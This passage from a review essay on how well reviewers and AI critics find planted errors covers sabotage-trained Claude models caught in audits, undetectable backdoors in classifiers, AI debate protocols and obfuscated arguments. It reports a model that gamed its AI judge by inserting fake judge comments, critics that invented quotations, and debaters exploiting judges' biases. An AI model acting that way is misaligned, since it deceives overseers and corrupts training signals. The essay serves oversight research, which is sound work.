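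The models in most of these tests had to answer without reasoning step by step. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason first, it became almost as good at listing the words that fitted a rule as at judging them one by one. In that experiment the model was writing keys rather than reviewing them, but a reviewer could presumably catch omissions the same way, by checking every candidate, provided it had a list of them.

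If reviewers mostly remove wrong entries, the errors that remain will mostly be omissions. In 43,227 scored items from a system in use, Chen and colleagues found about ten omissions for every wrong entry. An AI model judged those errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The same study also found a problem with using AI-written tests as evidence that a program is faulty. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote tests for programming problems. The tests rejected at least 94% of the faulty programs, but they also rejected between 58% and 81% of the correct ones, often because the model had worked out the wrong expected answer.

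Chen and colleagues used a simple remedy for tests that wrongly reject correct programs. They ran each set of tests on one program they knew to be correct, and discarded the set if the program failed. The remaining tests wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs. But this method discarded 61% to 80% of the sets, and it requires a correct program, which a reviewer may not have.

### Models trained to sabotage

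Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs that it might work against the company or its users. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the planted error was a whole model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two others that had no such training. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

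An automated auditor tested the five models in a wide range of situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one and each of the others a less than 50% chance. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

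On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its overall scores and summaries for the other two looked much like those for the harmless models. Yet it had produced clear examples of sabotage by both and almost always flagged them correctly in its notes on individual transcripts. This evidence was lost when the auditor combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

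The auditor had therefore noticed the problem but failed to report it to the person who had to decide. That is probably easier to fix than a failure to notice. For example, the auditor could always pass on the worst transcripts along with the averages. The comparison was also unusually hard in one respect, because the two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones.

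The audit was easy in other respects. All three saboteurs sometimes took plainly destructive actions, and they also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Such an audit may miss models that sabotage more subtly, hide their intentions or recognise when someone is testing them, and Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat the test with models like these.

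Subtler sabotage seems to be much harder to find. In a 2026 benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the best auditor of sabotaged research code did clearly better than chance but located the flaw only about half the time.

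## Which conditions help the finder and which help the hider?

The detection rates reported so far range from 3%, for programmers nobody had asked to think about security, to nearly 100%, for the students at Rice. The people, the errors and the search conditions all differed. An organisation can choose some of those conditions, such as how many reviewers it assigns and what it lets them see.

### Adding more reviewers

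If *n* reviewers work independently and each has the same chance *p* of finding an error, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Rice, two pairs of students audited each program. The instructors' summary of the results is ambiguous, so there are two possible values of *p*, the chance that a pair finds a given hack. If two-thirds of the hacks were caught by both pairs, *p* × *p* is about 0.67 and *p* is about 0.82, so both pairs would miss about 3% of the hacks. If each pair found two-thirds of the hacks it examined, *p* is about 0.67 and both would miss about 11%. Both pairs missed only one hack. That fits the first reading if the class planted about 30 hacks and the second if it planted about nine, but the instructors didn't give the total.

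The BMJ's reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. By the same formula, three reviewers together would catch 64% of the errors, and seven about 91%.

These figures are too optimistic because the formula treats every error as equally hard to find. Suppose that half the errors in a paper are easy, so each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance is 35%, but using that average in the formula gives the wrong answer:

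| Reviewers | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 83% | 99% |

The first few reviewers find most of the easy errors, and after that each new reviewer mostly reports errors the others have already found. Some errors are easier to find than others. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error.

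The hard bug in Pvote is a more extreme case. If each expert had a 5% chance of finding it, Yee and Wagner would have needed 14 experts for an even chance that at least one would find it. A skilled hider will try to plant errors this hard to find, so the average detection rate for honest errors is a poor guide to how many reviewers it takes to catch a planted one.

Reviewers may also share blind spots, and AI reviewers seem particularly prone to this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made mistakes on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes. This made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A common formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), gives the same figure. By that formula, a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer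 than five independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, and using more than five made almost no difference. Choosing the best models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes, as were models from the same developer.

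Those studies tested verdicts and answers, but searches for errors in papers show a similar shortfall. Six independent models that each found half the errors would together find 98%, but the six models that Nguyen and colleagues combined found 83%. The models could share blind spots, or some of the errors could be hard for any reviewer to find. These explanations are difficult to separate because both would lead reviewers to miss the same errors.

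### Estimating what everyone missed

An editor with several reviews might want to know how many errors remain. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, and they solve it with capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, and later catch a second group. If half of the marked animals are in the second group, that group probably contains about half of the population.

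Software engineers have used the same method with two reviewers' lists of errors. If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* errors are on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For example, if the reviewers find 20 and 15 errors and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five should remain.

This simple version also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In the example of easy and hard errors, suppose a document contains 50 of each. Each reviewer would find about 35, and about 18 or 19 would be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total would be 66 instead of 100, so the editor would expect about 15 remaining errors when there were about 48.

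An error that nobody can find appears on neither list, so it doesn't affect the estimate. If the Pvote experts had used this method, they would have got the same estimate whether the program contained ten bugs as hard to find as the one they missed, or none.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested six versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. The professionals had searched program specifications containing 15 to 29 known errors. The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, the version that performed best overall had a median estimate 27% below the true number, even though it allowed for some errors being harder to find than others. Other versions came closer on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. Briand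 and colleagues considered none of the versions satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining errors. They improved the estimates by separating errors that many inspectors had found from those that few had found. But in *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used honest errors in students' documents, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. The estimates were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

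Another way to estimate how many errors remain is to plant some and see what share the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 16 of 20 planted errors and also report 40 honest ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were 50 honest errors and 10 remain. But if reviewers are only half as likely to catch an honest error as a planted one, there were 100 and 60 remain. Briand and colleagues cite software researchers who argued that planted errors are much easier to find, because the errors programmers naturally make are hard to imitate.

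### Needing one survivor or one discovery

How often a hider succeeds also depends on how many errors have to survive. Suppose a hider plants four errors and the finder has an independent 50% chance of catching each. If the hider needs only one error to survive, it succeeds 94% of the time. If a single discovery defeats the hider, all four errors must survive, which happens only 6% of the time.

The rule varies between fields:

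| Field | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| Software security | One exploitable flaw may be enough for an attacker, so the finder has to catch them all. |
| Codeforces | One input that breaks a program is enough to defeat it. |
| Mathematical proofs | One broken step shows that the proof is flawed, though its author may be able to repair it. |
| Peer review | One fatal error is enough to reject a paper, but repairing the paper requires finding every serious error. |
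| Fraud | One false invoice can start an investigation that exposes the rest. |
| Audits of AI models | One clear act of sabotage may be enough to stop a release. |

Whether finding one flaw is enough to stop a saboteur depends partly on how people respond. If a company throws out all the saboteur's code, it removes every planted flaw, but if it repairs only the flaw its reviewers found, any others remain. This gives saboteurs another reason to make flaws look like honest mistakes, since colleagues rarely throw out all of someone's work over a typo.

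An organisation could give finders an advantage by rejecting any work that contains an error, but it would also reject much honest work. Judging by the minor errors that Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported in published papers, a journal with this rule could publish very few papers. The rule is more practical for errors that honest people rarely make, such as repeated patients in a trial's records.

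### Comparing the help that finders get

The earlier experiments allow a rough comparison of three kinds of help:

| Help | Result without it | Result with it | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to look for security problems | 3% of reviewers found one flaw and 21% found another | 46% and 61% | No sound code, so false alarms are unknown |
| A statement that the code contains a vulnerability | Reviewers had missed it on their first look | 46% of them then found the familiar flaw and 13% found the less familiar one | The second look also gave them more time |
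| A trial's patient records | Carlisle identified false data in 2% of trials | 44% | Some requests for records followed suspicion |

A warning seems to help mostly by changing what people look for. In the vacation program, some reviewers missed both the vulnerability and an ordinary bug. When Braz and colleagues told them about a vulnerability and let them look again, none reported the ordinary bug, perhaps because nobody had asked about it. Eight people who missed the vulnerability said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it. Finding one error can therefore stop someone from finding another, as may have happened to some of the BMJ's reviewers.

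Extra time, like a warning, may not make up for missing knowledge. In the follow-up experiment, Braz and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice private details going into the error log, but not significantly more likely to notice the outdated password method. A reviewer may spot a password in a log by reading slowly, but can't recognise an outdated method that way without already knowing it has become unsafe.

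Reminders don't always work. Cochrane looked at two studies in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check items on reporting checklists. The emails probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their research. This outcome differs from the one Braz and colleagues measured, because it also depended on authors acting on the reviewers' comments.

A finder who is told where to look has less to read but still has to recognise the error. The Pvote experts had such a pointer and still missed the hard bug. None of these studies compared reviewers with and without a pointer, so the size of its benefit is unknown. It would presumably help most with a flaw that is obvious once someone reads the right line, and less with one that depends on several parts of a program, the kind that Chromium OS reviewers often missed.

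Access to records can matter more than any of these conditions, because some errors don't appear in what the finder normally sees. More reviewers or a warning would not have helped with the medical trials whose only known faults were in the patient data.

Checkable evidence of an error mainly helps the person judging the objection, because it lets them accept a correct objection that only one reviewer raised. The estimate that three BMJ reviewers together catch 64% of errors assumes that the editor accepts every such objection. If the editor believed only objections raised by at least two of the three, the panel would catch about 20% of the errors, fewer than one reviewer catches alone.

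The editor might still prefer that stricter rule because it reduces false alarms. If each of the three reviewers independently objected to 10% of the sound items, about 27% of those items would draw at least one objection, but only about 3% would draw two or more. When each objection comes with a witness that the editor can check, the editor can accept a correct objection from one reviewer without also accepting the false ones.

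AI models also lose correct answers when they vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A judge who didn't know the law would need other evidence, such as the relevant statute, to tell which dissenting model was right.

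Payment can attract finders who would otherwise never look. Swiss Post, which develops an electronic voting system, pays outsiders who report flaws in it. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) lists €27,600 in rewards since the previous update. One outsider had found a flaw that could in theory have let someone invalidate an election by introducing voting cards they controlled, and Swiss Post repaired it.

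Payment also attracts wrong reports. A year later, Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2022* (2022) mentions three reports that the company rejected because they could not be reproduced or did not identify a vulnerability. At a 2024 hacking contest with prizes, people sent in 42 reports about SIV, another voting system. According to SIV's *DEF CON 2024 Report* (2024), only a handful identified weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

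Rewards therefore work best when the judge can easily check reports or when finders are penalized for wrong ones, and both are true on Codeforces. But none of these examples shows how much rewards raise the detection rate. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same work, with the same known errors, to reviewers with and without a reward.

### Flaws that no practical search can find

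All these kinds of help work only if some practical search could reveal the error. Mathematicians have proved, under some widely accepted assumptions, that no practical search can reveal certain errors.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires another company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with the right key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. On ordinary applications, the model performs as well as one without a backdoor, so the bank's usual tests don't detect the backdoor.

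They proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject":

- **If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions**, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Even if the bank could also query the original model, it could not feasibly find a single application on which the two disagreed.
- **If the bank can inspect the whole model and its training data**, the company can still add an undetectable backdoor when it uses certain simple training methods. No efficient test could tell the altered model from an honest one meaningfully better than guessing.

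"Efficient" means the test takes a practical amount of computing. A bank with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Modern encryption relies on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them, and if one were false, the result that depends on it would no longer hold.

More reviewers wouldn't help the bank, because *p* in the formula for several reviewers would be so close to zero that any realistic number of them would almost certainly all miss the backdoor.

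The second result is much narrower than the first. It doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from people who can inspect its internal workings. Goldwasser and colleagues left open which other training methods are vulnerable. Neither result applies to errors in research papers, mathematical proofs or ordinary readable programs. The results show only that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that anyone has used one.

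The bank may still be able to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could require proof that the company carried out the training correctly, including that it made its random choices honestly, just as a homeowner who can't see behind the tiles can have an inspector present when the builder puts in the waterproof layer. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training. It also works only if the bank already knows how it wants the model trained, and many clients hire a company because they don't know this.

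Goldwasser and colleagues considered two other defences. First, the bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but they proved that some backdoors survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model processes it, which can drown out the tiny changes that activate the backdoor. The bank would need to know roughly how large those changes are, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

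## What does the evidence imply for AI debate and critique?

No amount of extra reviewing would expose the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Researchers designed debate and critique for more hopeful cases, where an AI finder can detect a flaw that the human judge would miss. The judge relies on the finder to point out the flaw, but still has to tell real flaws from invented ones.

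### How a debate works

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit or one gives up. A human judge picks the winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Critique is a shorter version, in which one system answers and another points out flaws.

In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

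Alice's objection depends on all three steps of finding an error. She has to notice the passport problem, which the judge had overlooked. She has to demonstrate it, perhaps by showing the usual waiting time. Then the judge has to believe her over Bob. Bob's reply goes through the same steps, because he is now trying to find an error in Alice's objection. If neither side can show any evidence, debate doesn't help. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

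A debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, so the judge can settle a very large question by checking one small claim. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of that range. At least one count must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

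This works because Bob can count primes himself, so he always knows which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. But their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

People would judge debates only while training the system. Afterwards it could answer questions without debating, and the hope is that it would answer truthfully because it had kept losing debates when it lied.

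### Arguments with a fault that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated and judged questions, mostly about physics. Dishonest debaters won by being evasive or changing what their earlier statements meant, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a wrong conclusion through a faulty step neither side can locate.

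Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument. One step is faulty, and the conclusion depends on it. The honest debater knows the answer is wrong because they worked out the right one another way, but neither debater knows which step is faulty. When the judge asks where the error is, the honest debater can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

If the honest debater could name the faulty step, the judge would need to check only that one. Otherwise the judge has to check steps at random. This table assumes that the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument has one fault or none:

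| Steps checked | Chance of finding the fault, if there is one | Chance that the argument is faulty, if every checked step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |

After checking ten steps, the judge has learned almost nothing. If the judge sides with whoever says there is a fault somewhere, every long argument will lose, because a dishonest debater can say that about a sound argument too. If the judge instead trusts any argument in which nobody can locate a fault, every obfuscated argument will win.

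Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, to illustrate the problem. A standard test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could insist that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain value and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number, and nobody knew how to do that when Barnes and Christiano wrote. They didn't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest and dishonest arguments look so different, but the arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.

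Something similar happened by accident when Carlos Simpson disputed Vladimir Voevodsky's theorem but couldn't point to the faulty step.

According to Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. But they didn't report how often these arguments fooled judges, so the objection rests on examples. In free-flowing debates, obfuscation was less clearly useful because dishonest debaters already had simpler tactics.

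Honest arguments on the same questions could also be very long. In one case, the debaters had spelled out about 30 claims and were less than halfway through the argument. The judge also often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few faults. If the conclusion of a 100-step argument failed only when at least 20 steps were wrong, ten random checks would expose a bad argument about 90% of the time. But they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

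### Three replies from theory

Three later protocols change the rules so that an honest debater with limited computing power can still win.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have a debater write out its complete reasoning in steps that people could check. The opponent reads all of it and challenges any step that looks wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. In the 100-step example, the opponent can now find the fault by going through the steps and predicting what a person would say about each.

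"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. A company could therefore train a system to write long contracts while paying people to read only a few sentences of each.

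The proof assumes that the debater can write out all its reasoning and that careful people could judge every step. This is demanding because, as Barnes and Christiano had pointed out, experts are often rightly confident of things they couldn't explain step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

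In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, since one fault is enough to ruin it. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong. Bob wins because she doesn't know where the fault is either, so she can't show this.

The drawback is that honest arguments can fail in the same way. If all 100 steps are sound, Bob can still give each one 99%, and Alice gains little by showing that one estimate was a point too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims hardly affect the conclusion. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, which they consider the safer mistake. An honest Bob doesn't need stability, and he wins on average against a dishonest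 Alice while using about as much computing as she does.

The main theorem in an early version of this paper relied on a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler rule. After Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, Bob either disputes one of them or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

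Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result. Bob might then have to check all 50, but he can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

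If each paper's support is itself disputed, the debaters have to break the claims down further, and the chances of success at each level multiply. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate would catch a lie about once in 1,024 attempts. A 95% chance of catching it would require roughly 3,000 debates. That is a lot of judging, but far less than an exhaustive search, which would cover about 9.5 billion claims if every claim split into 99 smaller ones.

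Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to every individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against lies holds only on average. In their protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. They proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. To handle more delicate arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgments relate to each other.

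Only the 2023 protocol gives an honest debater a way to win when an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. Mathematical proofs have this form, but Lean can already check every step of a formal proof without a debate.

Other theorists are trying to use only one AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system convinces a verifier, and mentions obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

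All of these proofs define the right answer in terms of human judgment. They can show that a debate will lead the judge to a small claim that decides the answer, but they don't show that a real judge will judge that claim correctly if it is presented misleadingly.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues had more success when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, though this worked with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues then found that debates between stronger AI models helped both people and weaker models, again with a hidden text. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found much less consistent benefits when judges could see everything the debaters saw. In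 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude from this history that some early gains came from debaters supplying missing evidence, not from better checking.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could change people's minds when they started out wrong. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. In the basic version, each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

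The share of these participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that only 92 people took part in this version, so that small advantage over guessing could be luck. The debate group's final lead of about nine points over the group with a single adviser could be luck too. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

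Groups did better. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Debaters can also sway people without adding evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a common bias, such as respect for technical jargon or a preference for longer arguments. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

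Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and hadn't backfired with any of them. An ordinary debater's style might therefore matter less, but a debater trained for a long time against human judges might find something more effective.

The participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Either way, the two figures average about 52%, so debate did little to reveal the culprit.

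People who mentioned physical evidence when they explained their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge does better with something concrete to check, though it doesn't prove that looking at physical evidence made them more accurate.

A debater who tells only the truth can still steer a judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater often has several true arguments that would win, and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. For instance, a home inspector might report a real leak but select details that lead the homeowner to hire the inspector's friend's company for the repair.

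In a mathematical analysis of one form of doubly-efficient debate, Holland and colleagues found that a debater could slant its answers slightly without losing, and over many rounds pass the judge more and more information about a matter outside the question. They proposed adding a consistency check that limits this. They were partly motivated by evidence that the framing of true statements can mislead people, but their result covers only how much information reaches the judge, not how often real judges would be misled.

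### Debates with AI judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a large training run, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

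Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after the debate than the human participants were, so these results don't mean that people are better judges. It had probably learned many of the facts already, so its accuracy had less room to improve. But when the researchers instructed it to start from a false belief, debate didn't correct that belief. It chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards.

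Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check. One AI model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

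In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed correct verdicts from one unsuccessful pair. The judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, so a critic can apparently make a judge less careful. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

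All the models were better at checking answers than at producing them, as we'd expect from Leike's argument. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of the proposed answers. This was also true of the pairs in which the critic didn't help, so that advantage isn't enough for a critic to help. The critic also has to know something useful that the judge doesn't.

Rounds of debate after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. Critique therefore seems to work as well as debate for judging finished answers on tasks like these, and it takes less compute.

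Training is a harder test because the systems can learn which mistakes a particular judge makes. This can lead to reward hacking, where a system learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward.

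Researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the first model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer.

Peak accuracy was also slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

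The critic itself didn't become reliably honest. In early tests it learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also makes subtle errors harder to explain. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic partly compensated for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think systems trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

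In another experiment, a critic rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself learned to do so accurately. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, so noticing errors was evidently easier for it than convincing the judge of them.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that harder problems would have changed the result.

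All of these experiments treat a debater as lying when it defends a false answer, even if it believes that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead asked four AI models for their views on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder. But when another AI model compared pairs of arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debaters' beliefs. The debaters also tended to choose whichever side they expected the judge to favour.

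### How far the human evidence carries over

The programmers, referees and auditors in the earlier studies had limited time and often had little reason to search hard. Developers, however, can run an AI critic on every page of a document many times and reward it for each real error it finds. They can also give it all the files and records, which human reviewers seldom get. The experience at *Anaesthesia* suggests that this access could matter a great deal.

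Because AI systems can be copied, they also allow a kind of questioning that is impossible with people. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy answers without information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater therefore has to work out every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

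Colleagues exposed many workplace frauds because they knew things the records didn't show. A copy of the AI system that did the work might know even more than a colleague. But it also has whatever goals the original had, so getting it to tell the truth is difficult.

Copies of a critic are also likely to share its blind spots, so running it 1,000 times won't reveal an error that it lacks the knowledge to recognise. Combining different models may add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

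Kenton and colleagues used the same model as both solver and critic. This keeps the two sides equally skilled, which the human studies rarely managed, but a solver's honest error may also look right to the critic. Obfuscated arguments depend on a similar limit, since they work only when the honest side can't find the flaw either.

A hider may also be much more capable than anyone checking its work. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method became less successful as that system grew stronger. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work that found larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. So in a debate between equally capable models, the finder may keep up with the hider while the judge falls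 behind both.

The human studies provide little evidence about a hider that gets thousands of attempts and learns from each verdict. Yee, for example, had no chance to revise the bugs in Pvote after seeing what the reviewers caught. In training, an AI hider and its critic both get that feedback constantly. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that both may learn about the judge's weaknesses as well as about mathematics.

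The human evidence probably tells us more about how well AI critics can notice and demonstrate errors than about whether judges will believe them. There is no obvious reason why an AI critic would notice an omission more easily than a person would, or why an input that makes a program fail would be less convincing when an AI system supplies it. But AI debaters may practise thousands of times on the judge they will face, or on a similar one, and few human judges have faced two advocates with that kind of practice.

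### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

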